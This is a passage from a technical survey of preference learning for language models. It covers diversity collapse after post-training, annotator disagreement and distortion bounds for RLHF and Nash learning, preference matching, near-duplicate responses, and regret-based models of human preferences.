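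It is also uncertain how much of α is a bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity and relevance, and a base model may give the clearer one a higher probability. This objection applies more strongly to a second test, which didn't control for quality at all. In that test, five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs from four preference datasets. The lowest figure is within sampling error of chance, and GPT-4, not people, labeled one of the datasets.

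### Diversity in trained models

Trained models do often lose variety. Zhang and colleagues measured how much repeated responses to the same prompt differed in meaning. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models, this diversity fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, it said California about 95% of the time.

Their remedy is to ask the model for several responses and the probability of each. In creative writing this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, and in the Tulu model after DPO it brought diversity back to about 15%. Human judges rated pairs of the resulting jokes 3.0 on a four-point scale of dissimilarity, compared with 1.8 for jokes from ordinary requests. These results show that post-training hides much of the base model's variety without erasing it. They are weaker evidence that typicality bias is the cause,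 because the remedy could work equally well if something else had narrowed the responses.

Several findings suggest that annotator bias explains at most part of the loss of output diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tracks three versions of Olmo 3 through training. The version trained on written-out reasoning lost most of its diversity of meaning during supervised fine-tuning, when it was imitating example answers and had not yet learned from comparisons. DPO had a larger effect on the version trained on broader data. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case: models that should have picked evenly among several options gave the same one in over 94% of calls. Comparing them with their base models linked the problem to post-training, but not to annotators in particular. *Sample What You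 Say* (2026) describes the collapse as growing at every stage of post-training, and lists typicality bias and sharpening as two proposed causes.

Tuned models don't always have too little variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares four small Gemma and Qwen models with people. It uses the collision ratio, which is the chance that two of a model's responses to a prompt match, divided by the chance that two people's responses match. If people split 80 to 20 between two answers, their responses match 68% of the time. A model that splits 50 to 50 matches itself 50% of the time, so its ratio is 0.74 and it is too diverse. A model that splits 95 to 5 has a ratio of 1.33 and is too uniform.

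On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the study measured how similar two solutions were, the models' initial ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, above and below the human level. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios toward 1. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A divergence of 0.01, for example, allows a difference of at most ten percentage points.

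This doesn't contradict the theory of typicality bias, which predicts that preference optimization leaves a model more uniform than its reference policy. A model can become more uniform than it was and still be more varied than people. The guarantee also concerns imitation, where the target is the human distribution. Under preference optimization with a typicality bias, the target is already too narrow, so more comparisons only bring the policy closer to it. How often preference optimization reduces diversity in practice seems to depend on the task. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Robert Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF made summaries less diverse but had no meaningful effect on the diversity of responses to general instructions.

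## Treating disagreement between people as noise

The argument for sharpening also assumes that annotators share one utility. If they want different things, a majority can outvote a minority that cares much more about the outcome.

Suppose 60% of users value response A at 0.3 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The annotators are a random sample of these users, and each follows the logit rule with β = 10. A then wins

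$$0.6\,\sigma(3) + 0.4\,\sigma(-10) \approx 0.57$$

of the comparisons. With equal reference odds and τ = 0.1, a KL-regularized policy gives A about 95% of the time. Yet the average utility is only 0.18 for A, against 0.40 for B.

More careful annotators would make this worse, and noisier ones would correct it:

| β | Comparisons that A wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 10 | 57% |
| infinity | 60% |

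B wins whenever β is below about 5.3. For small gaps the logistic function is nearly a straight line, $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$, so the vote share depends on the average utility gap. People who hardly care choose almost at random, so their votes mostly cancel out, while people who care a lot choose consistently. At high β, everyone chooses consistently, so the vote share depends only on how many people prefer each option.

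So noise can carry information about intensity, but only if everyone has about the same β, because comparisons determine only the product of β and utility. If the 40% valued B at 0.1 but had a β of 10, while the rest had a β of 1, B would still win 55% of the comparisons, even though its average utility would be 0.04 and A's would be 0.18.

### How much average utility a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss using distortion, a concept from voting theory, assuming that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows the logit rule with the same β. For a given population, the paper divides the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach by the average utility of the method's policy. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations, given unlimited comparisons. In the example, always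 giving A has a ratio of 0.40/0.18, or about 2.2, so any method that does so has a distortion of at least 2.2.

To find the distortion of RLHF, it helps to know which response wins when people disagree. Let $D$ be the distribution that supplies responses for comparison. The Borda score of a response, named after an 18th-century voting theorist, is its chance of beating a response drawn from $D$. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by this score. At the best fit, a small change in $r(y)$ no longer improves the likelihood, which requires

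$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$

The left side is the Borda score of $y$, and the right side increases with $r(y)$, so a higher score always means a higher reward. Without a KL limit, RLHF and DPO therefore both put all their probability on the response with the highest Borda score.

A response can win this way by being everyone's second choice. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. From their anonymous comparisons, a model that assumed a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them likes. Similarly, when one simulated annotator preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other preferred 30 to 50, the trained model wrote many medium-length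 sentences. When the comparisons came from a single simulated annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many responses, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta) - 1/2} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

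The left-hand fraction is the slope of the choice curve near indifference divided by its average slope up to the largest possible gap. At β = 5 it is about 2.53. To see why, suppose 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. People then split almost exactly 50 to 50 on every pair of responses, and a slight adjustment makes the ties exact. The special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but no method can identify it.

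| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true figure for RLHF lies between the two columns. For large β, it is at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable loss. Gölz and colleagues suggest that β might be about 4.6, the value at which a person picks the worst response over the best one 1% of the time. They call the resulting bound of 2.34 "quite reasonable", though it allows a method to lose more than half of the attainable utility. If each person supplies several comparisons, the bound covers only methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other response. A more complex method might do better by using the connections between one person's answers.

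### Nash learning from human feedback

One method achieves the lowest possible distortion. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't fit a reward. It treats alignment as a game between two policies and looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In practice, engineers approximate the solution by training a policy against versions of itself. Both players have the same options, so the solution wins at least half the time against every allowed rival, including the policy with the highest average utility, $\pi_{\text{best}}$.

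The bound follows in two steps. For a person with utilities $u$ between 0 and 1, the shape of the logistic curve guarantees that

$$P(y \succ z) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u(y) - \big(\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12\big)\,u(z).$$

Now draw $y$ from the Nash policy and $z$ from $\pi_{\text{best}}$, and average over people and responses. The left side can't be negative, so, writing $U$ for average utility,

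$$\frac{U(\pi_{\text{best}})}{U(\pi_{\text{Nash}})} \;\le\; \frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta) - 1/2}.$$

This holds under any KL limit, provided both policies obey it.

RLHF has no such protection. A KL limit can force it to choose between two responses that annotators hardly ever compared. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses. Almost everyone values c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0, while a minority values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Nearly all comparisons involve c, which almost always wins. With β = 10 and a minority of 3 in 10,000, b beats c in 0.035% of their comparisons and a beats c in 0.027%. If c is common enough in the data, b therefore gets a higher reward than a.

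The reference policy almost never gives c and splits its answers between a and b. The KL limit lets the new policy shift freely between a and b but not to c, so RLHF gives b nearly every time. The resulting average utility is about 0.0003, compared with 0.1 for a. The ratio between them is over 300 and grows exponentially with β in this construction. Nash learning mostly gives a, because a beats b in 73% of direct comparisons.

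These are worst cases over all possible populations. They don't show how common such populations are, how much a typical population loses, or which method is better for a particular one. Nash learning doesn't help when there are only two responses, and in the opening example it also always gives A.

Nash learning can even do worse than RLHF. This happens, for example, when β is still 10 and 60% of users value A at 1, B at 0.7 and C at 0, while 40% value A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.7. A beats B 57% of the time and C 60% of the time, so Nash learning always gives A, for an average utility of 0.60. If all three responses appear equally often, B has the highest Borda score because it beats C 98% of the time. RLHF without a KL limit therefore gives B, for an average utility of 0.82.

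RLHF's good result in that example depended partly on how often annotators saw each response. If A and B appear equally often but C makes up less than about 16% of the responses shown, RLHF switches to A, even though nobody's preferences have changed. More data wouldn't help. This dependence disappears when everyone shares one utility.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for different political groups and calculated Borda scores. For 306 questions, changing how often each option appears could change the ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner. In half of the 306 cases, it was enough to shift less than 23% of the probability from some options to others. So most questions had a stable ranking, but for one in five the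 result depended partly on who designed the comparisons. (Survey options are a rough substitute for chatbot responses, since there are only a few of them and people see them all.)

The exponential result also needs comparisons drawn from a very different distribution than the reference policy. In ordinary RLHF the two distributions are usually close, and Gölz and colleagues leave RLHF's distortion in that case as an open question. They are more worried about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a single Bradley–Terry model to users' votes on chatbots. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often. If it pairs models unevenly enough, the distortion of a Bradley–Terry ranking has no upper limit.

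### Preference collapse and preference matching

Even when the reward model correctly represents how annotators voted, the minority's answer can almost disappear from the policy's output. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. A small τ can cause it by exaggerating the majority's lead, but so can the reference policy. If annotators are evenly split but the reference policy gives A 999 times as often as B, the optimized policy still gives B only 0.1% of the time.

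Such lopsided odds are common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually assigned one of them nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that this is due to differences in length, since longer texts are generally less probable. This weakens the case for calling the result a collapse of opinion, because a particular long text may be very improbable even when the policy often expresses the same view in other words.

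Their remedy is preference matching, the entropy-regularized rule with a weight of 1. A short calculation shows why the regularizer has to be the entropy. Suppose the objective adds a term $R(\pi_i)$ to the reward of each response $i$. At the maximum of $\sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i + R(\pi_i))$, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1,

$$r_i + \frac{d}{d\pi_i}\big[\pi_i R(\pi_i)\big] = \text{constant}.$$

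Matching means that $r_i = \log \pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this and integrating gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so only $-\log\pi$ matters, and its average is the entropy.

In the experiments, this plain version barely produced language. The perplexity of a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the ordinary KL penalty for responses to which the reference model assigns low probability and used the entropy bonus only for the rest. The gap between the policy and the reward model, measured by KL divergence on pairs of responses, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

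The better OPT figure comes from a run with the reward multiplied by ten, so even a perfect match would have been more lopsided than the vote. The entropy bonus also did not make the outputs more varied. In the same set of OPT runs, entropy fell from 1.85 under standard RLHF to between 1.51 and 1.71, and the responses became more than twice as long. These results show that the method moves pairwise probabilities toward the reward model's, but they are poor evidence that it preserves minority views.

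### Population shares or one best answer

Dumoulin and colleagues offer one reason to think a policy should reproduce population shares. If an annotator prefers A to B with probability $p^*(A)/(p^*(A)+p^*(B))$, fitting a reward amounts to estimating the distribution $p^*$, and a language model can then generate text from $p^*$ directly. But they acknowledge that $p^*$ isn't necessarily a good policy, and if some of the annotator's picks are mistakes, a policy that matches $p^*$ reproduces those too.

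Matching also reproduces shares of comparisons rather than shares of people. In the opening example, 60% of people prefer A, but matching would give A 57% of the time at β = 10 and 45% of the time at β = 1. At β = 10, matching would have an average utility of 0.27, better than always giving A but worse than always giving B.

Xiao and colleagues describe a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where it matters whether customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. This is a good reason to want a model that knows the split, but a weaker reason to want one that recommends each dish with the corresponding frequency, because a manager who asks once gets one recommendation, which doesn't reveal the split. A model that always answered "about 80% would prefer the meat dish" would be far more useful and would need no randomness.

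Fairness provides a better argument. Suppose people use the system many times, and it gives A in a share $p$ of its answers. In the opening example, the majority then gets an average utility of $0.3p$ and the minority gets $1-p$. Always giving B maximizes the overall average but leaves 60% of people with nothing. Some theorists prefer to maximize Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, which is zero if anybody gets nothing. That means choosing $p$ to maximize

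$$0.6\log(0.3p) + 0.4\log(1-p).$$

The maximum is at $p = 0.6$, the majority's share of the population. The intensities 0.3 and 1 don't affect the result, so in this case the fair policy reproduces population shares.

But this argument relies on a product, which needs a meaningful zero for each person's utility, and comparisons don't provide one. Adding 5 to all of one person's utilities leaves that person's choices unchanged but can change which policy has the largest product. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of people's rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on such constants. They use equal weights but call this choice "inherently a social and policy question".

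The strength of each side's argument depends on the question. Xiao and colleagues want matching only where there is no single correct answer. Even there, a system has other options, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* lists several of them. The system can show several responses, write a statement that most people would accept, or follow a preference that the user has stated. Sampling in proportion to the population makes the most sense for repeated creative work, where a user would tire of the same answer. For a contested political question, describing the disagreement seems better than picking one side at random.

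### Near-duplicate responses

Matching shares also requires deciding what counts as one answer. Suppose half of people want answer P and half want answer Q, and there are ten paraphrases of P but only one version of Q. If annotators choose from all eleven texts, Q gets 50% of the picks and each paraphrase gets 5%. Under IIA, those 10-to-1 odds must also hold when annotators choose between Q and a single paraphrase, but the true split is 50 to 50. The logit fit therefore gives Q a reward that is $\ln 10$, or 2.3, too high, and a policy with τ = 0.1 would output Q almost every time.

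Showing the texts in pairs corrects the reward but not the policy. All eleven texts then get the same reward, so preference matching, like any softmax rule, produces P 91% of the time.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, call these effects "perverse incentives". In one of their examples, 60% of people like messages of one type and 40% like the other. Shown two messages of the popular type and one of the other, people choose them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, so the fit gives the unpopular type the higher reward. More generally, suppose annotators choose among $k$ messages from the reference policy, and a fraction $\zeta$ of its messages are of the popular type. As the data grow, both standard RLHF and DPO converge on the unpopular type if the majority's share is below

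$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^k}{1 - \zeta^k - (1-\zeta)^k}.$$

With pairs, $F$ is one half for any $\zeta$, so the majority wins, as it should. But with four messages and $\zeta = 0.8$, the majority needs more than 66% to win. A reference policy that gives people what they like can therefore cause RLHF to give them the opposite.

To test this on a real reward model, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. A simulated annotator looked for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time, and picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases. The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model on 800 of these choices. When each training choice was between one answer from each model, the reward model predicted about 70% of test comparisons correctly. When each was between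 one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%. The 70% was now split among three GPT-4 answers, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, less often than the GPT-3.5 answer at 30%. The experiment used only one prompt and a simulated annotator, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the prompt.

Most preference data avoid this failure because they consist of pairs. Converting a full ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, also avoids it, because each person ranks all the paraphrases they like above the answer they don't.

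Even when it learns from pairwise comparisons, a method that reproduces preference shares can favor a less popular type of response if that type has more variants. Xu and colleagues analyze inclusive learning, which uses the policy's own log-probabilities as rewards and therefore has nearly the same target as preference matching. Suppose there are ten popular messages and 100 unpopular ones, and people prefer the popular type 60 to 40. Each popular message is then 1.5 times as likely as each unpopular one, so the popular type gets only 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, of the answers. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favor long responses, since there are many more ways to phrase a thousand words than ten.

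Near-duplicates can also distort an ordinary reward model if people disagree, because extra copies of a response change the average opponent in the Borda score. In the example with three responses, paraphrases of C could decide whether RLHF chose A or B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a repair by Procaccia and colleagues, who weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. Ten paraphrases then count for little more than one. The repair needs a measure of how similar two texts are, and engineers have to decide whether, for instance, the same advice given kindly or bluntly counts as one response or two.

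### What learning user types can repair

If anonymous votes don't show how strongly people hold their preferences, one remedy is to identify who cast each vote. Shirali and colleagues divide people into user types, each with its own reward function, and ask how much information about the annotators a method needs to find the single policy with the highest average reward. A single policy is necessary when the system can't tell which type of user it is serving, and may be preferable for questions of fact or safety.

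With anonymous data, finding the average reward is impossible for any continuous choice rule, however many comparisons there are. A little information helps. If $\Delta_u$ is the reward gap for type $u$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap, the vote share is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u).$$

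DPO in effect uses only the first term. Shirali and colleagues need pairs of labels from the same person to estimate the variance. If people differ a lot, knowing one of a person's answers makes another much easier to predict. The two labels can be about different prompts, and the person's type can be unknown.

In the opening example with β = 1, the first term gives A 44.5% of the vote, and the correction raises this to 45.1%, close to the true 45.2%. At β = 10, the formula gives 156%, because the groups are too far apart for an approximation around their average. The correction is therefore most accurate when disagreement is mild, which is also when ordinary DPO does the least harm.

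Suppose instead that a representative of every type judges every pair. There is then an exact method, which keeps only the comparisons on which all types agree. Each type's odds of preferring A to B are $e^{\Delta_u}$, and independent odds multiply, so among the unanimous comparisons

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})} = \prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}.$$

The exponent is the average gap times the number of types, which is what the method needs. But unanimity may be extremely rare. In the opening example, with three representatives from the majority and two from the minority, unanimous votes would favor B by about 60,000 to 1, as they should, but only about one comparison in 9,400 would be unanimous.

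Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly on the votes and reliably finds the best policy has to discard every comparison on which voters disagree. Developers can use those comparisons by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, but they then have to train and store all those models.

In an experiment with Llama-3-8B, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Using only labels on which all three agreed raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies trained directly on the labels. They produced these labels by asking the simulated annotators repeatedly until all three agreed, and the comparison doesn't account for this extra labeling. Real annotators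 would probably give the same answers if asked again.

Identifying types in advance may not be necessary. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, under certain structural assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of types. How long a person takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

None of this puts different people's utilities on a common scale. A separate reward model for each type, fitted with β = 1, recovers that type's utilities multiplied by its own β. If one type chooses more reliably and has twice the β of another, its utilities count twice as much in the average, even if both types care equally. Developers would have to measure each type's β independently or decide how much weight each type should get.

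## When annotators judge decisions and the optimizer adds up rewards

Even an annotator who never makes a mistake can mislead the optimizer if the two score different things. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators compared only the reward collected within each short clip, which the optimizer added up over longer stretches. But someone who sees a car speeding toward a wall will probably dislike the clip even if it ends before the crash.

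### Partial return and regret

Let a segment $\xi$ consist of $n$ steps, with state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ at step $t$. Its partial return is the reward collected along the way:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t, a_t).$$

The usual model of annotators applies the logistic rule to the difference between two partial returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose applying it to regret instead, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward that is still possible on average from state $s$, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the same total when the next action is $a$. The optimal advantage of an action is

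$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Regret adds up the shortfalls:

$$\text{regret}(\xi) = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^*(s_t, a_t).$$

If actions have certain results, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the immediate reward plus $V^*(s_{t+1})$. The values of the states in between then cancel, leaving

$$\text{regret}(\xi) = V^*(s_0) - \big[G(\xi) + V^*(s_n)\big].$$

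For example, suppose a van loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach its goal. Two clips both start five steps from the goal. In one the van takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away:

| | Toward the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Best possible total at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Best possible total from the end of the clip | −3 | −7 |
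| Regret | 0 | 4 |

With β = 1, the partial return model predicts an even split between the clips. The regret model predicts that 98% of picks will favor the van that approaches its goal.

The models also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it was still a bad decision if the ticket cost more than its expected payout. The two models agree if both segments start in the same state, have deterministic outcomes and run to the end of the task, because no reward then falls outside the segments.

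### Which model fits people better

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online to deliver a package by van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each step usually cost 1 or 2. Participants practiced driving and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They fitted a separate reward scale for each model, which is equivalent to fitting β, and tested each model's predictions on held-out data.

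The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the probability given to a person's actual pick was typically about 57% under regret, 54% under partial return and 50% under guessing. Regret is clearly better than partial return, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. A second test supports regret more directly, because people's picks still depended on how much each segment improved the van's prospects among pairs with the same difference in partial return.

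The experiment may have favored the regret model somewhat, since Knox and colleagues told participants to maximize the van's overall financial outcome. But the researchers also deliberately made the best route hard to find from most squares, and the regret model assumes that people can recognize it.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked which kind of preference would be more useful to a learner. They prove that if people judged by regret, unlimited comparisons would always identify the best policies. Only segments containing only best actions have zero regret, so these segments rank highest, and their actions show what to do in each state. The proof holds whether or not people make random errors.

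Partial return has no such guarantee. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. Someone who compares partial returns without error ranks winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. In principle, the size of the prize could be inferred from random errors, because people make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger. With β = 1, however, people would wrongly pick the safe result over a win about once in 8,100 comparisons for a prize of 9 and once in 60,000 for a prize of 11. Someone who judged by regret would immediately reveal whether the gamble was worth taking, because if it was, they would prefer it to the safe action even when it lost.

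Tasks of varying length cause a more practical problem, because adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. The constant is harmless when the policy gives a single response to a prompt, but a longer path collects it more times. If each of the van's steps earned +1 instead of −1, the best policy would be to drive around forever. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't distinguish these two rewards under the partial return model, because the constant cancels. They can under the regret model, since the change turns good decisions into bad ones.

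These differences affected how many labels each model needed. Knox and colleagues split the human data into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward from each, and computed the best policy for it. They called a policy near-optimal if its normalized score was above 0.9, where 1 is optimal and 0 is random. With about 181 labels or more, both models always reached this level, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model reached it more often.

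Partial return did this well only because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve its performance. Without that batch, it did worse than random moves. With regret, the best possible totals change every time the learner adjusts the reward. The researchers used an approximation to avoid solving the whole task again at each step, but learning was still slower than with partial return.

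### Mistaking advantage for reward

If partial return describes people poorly, it is surprising that methods based on it work so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. Both models have the form

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\left(\sum_{\xi_1} g(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\xi_2} g(s_t,a_t)\right),$$

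where $g$ is the reward under one model and the optimal advantage under the other. The fitting procedure is the same in both cases. If people judge by regret, an engineer who thinks the procedure is learning a reward is really learning $A^*$.

Suppose the engineer learns $A^*$ exactly and then optimizes it as if it were a reward. In every state the best action has an advantage of 0 and the others have less, so no policy can total more than 0, and a policy reaches 0 only by taking a best action every time. $A^*$ and the true reward therefore have the same optimal policies. This holds at any discount factor, because discounting a future value of 0 leaves it at 0.

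In the van example, a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. A policy that maximizes the sum of advantages drives straight to the goal, as does one that maximizes the true reward. The policy is easier to learn from the advantages, because each step's advantage already shows whether the step was right. In simulations, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward. Reinforcement learning isn't even necessary, since the agent can take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

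However, a fitted advantage function has errors, and its overall level may be wrong. Suppose the fit is too high by a constant $c$, which makes no difference to comparisons between segments of equal length. A step toward the goal then scores $c$ and a step away scores $c - 2$. Driving one step forward and one step back brings the van to where it started and earns $2c - 2$:

| Error $c$ | Step toward goal | Step away | Loop of both steps | Result of adding up the scores |
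|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Van reaches the goal |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Van reaches the goal |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1 | Van drives back and forth forever |

An agent that takes the highest-scoring action at each step reaches the goal in all three cases. The error matters only when the optimizer adds up the scores, because it can then keep increasing its total by repeating a loop whose scores sum to a positive number. If every loop has a negative sum, the optimizer ends the task even when the best policy would continue indefinitely.

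Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs with labels generated from regret. Taking the highest-scoring action performed differently from adding up the scores in only 75 runs, and the analysis of loops correctly predicted the direction of the difference in 73. The average damage was therefore small, but it would be hard to anticipate in a new task because the researchers don't know what determines whether the best loop is positive or negative.

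They also partly fixed this by including segments that continue after the task has ended and counting the extra steps as zero reward. If one van arrives after a single step and then waits for two, while another drives for all three, the constant no longer cancels. The added segments moved the highest score in each state closer to zero, but not exactly to zero.

### Language models and a discount of zero

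For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the whole next response. Annotators compare single responses, so each segment is one step long. In the systems that Knox and colleagues discuss, including ChatGPT, the optimizer also treats each response as a separate one-step problem. This amounts to a discount factor of zero, meaning that later turns count for nothing. (PPO also treats the tokens within a response as a sequence of decisions, but the user doesn't act between those tokens.)

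Under the partial return model, this setting is hard to justify for a conversation, because one-step comparisons give no information about the discount factor and ignoring future rewards usually changes which policy is best. Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. Guessing what they meant earns an average reward of 0.5 and ends the conversation. Asking for clarification earns 0 but leads to an answer that earns 1. If annotators score only the immediate response, they tend to prefer the guess, and one-step optimization favors it too.

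Annotators who judge decisions would prefer the clarifying question by 0.5, because they already take the next turn into account. The fitted score is then an advantage rather than a reward, and choosing the highest-scoring response is correct. Knox and colleagues point out that this requires reinterpreting the score but not changing the training code. The interpretation is appealing because it removes an unexplained assumption, but their evidence that people judge by regret comes from a delivery game, and they didn't test it on conversations. The two models make identical predictions when a single response completes the task, so ordinary one-turn data can't show which is right.

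The distinction would matter more if developers trained a chatbot on the sum of its scores over a conversation. Their choice of zero point doesn't matter when each response is scored separately, but it affects a sum over many turns. If typical responses scored above zero, the chatbot could raise its total by prolonging the conversation.

### What people expect the agent to do next

Someone who prefers the clarifying question assumes that the chatbot will make good use of the reply. The optimal advantage builds in a stronger version of this assumption, because it values each action as if perfect decisions will follow. Two papers from 2025 replace it with other assumptions:

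| Score for action $a$ in state $s$ | Assumed behavior afterward |
|---|---|
| $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ | The best possible |
| $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^*(s)$ | That of the policy $\pi$ that produced the clip |
| $Q^{b}(s,a) - V^{b}(s)$ | That of a policy $b$ that the annotator imagines |

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, use the middle row. They argue that a learner needs to know which policy produced each clip. Otherwise it treats every clip as the work of an optimal agent and can mistake the effects of poor decisions for bad luck. In their setting, where the objective includes an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$, the score becomes

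$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha\big[\log \pi^*(a\mid s) - \bar D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*; s,a)\big].$$

The first term is the optimal advantage, written in terms of the optimal policy $\pi^*$. In the second term, $\bar D$ is the discounted sum of the KL divergences between the two policies at the states $\pi$ later visits. An action therefore scores lower if the agent that took it tends to behave badly afterward.

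Cho and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, with four datasets for each. It succeeded more often than contrastive preference learning, which uses the optimal advantage, in 22 of the 24 comparisons. On a bin-picking task with clips from a mixture of good and poor policies, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 18% for contrastive preference learning. A third method, which learns an ordinary reward and then optimizes it, did better than the new method in 10 of the 24 comparisons, even though a program had generated all the labels from estimated regret. This fits Knox and colleagues' finding that treating regret-based preferences as if they came from rewards often does little harm. But no people took part, so the results don't show whether annotators take account of which policy made a clip.

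Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, used the last row and did test people. In their main example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but an annotator who prefers it for that reason may lead an imperfect car to take it and drive off the edge.

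An ideal belief here is one that leads to the best policy the agent can reach with the available comparisons. If an annotator misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$, never makes random errors, and compares single steps, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in total reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 1 could reduce total reward by up to 100. Overrating one action while underrating the best alternative in the same state could double the loss, because the two errors add up.

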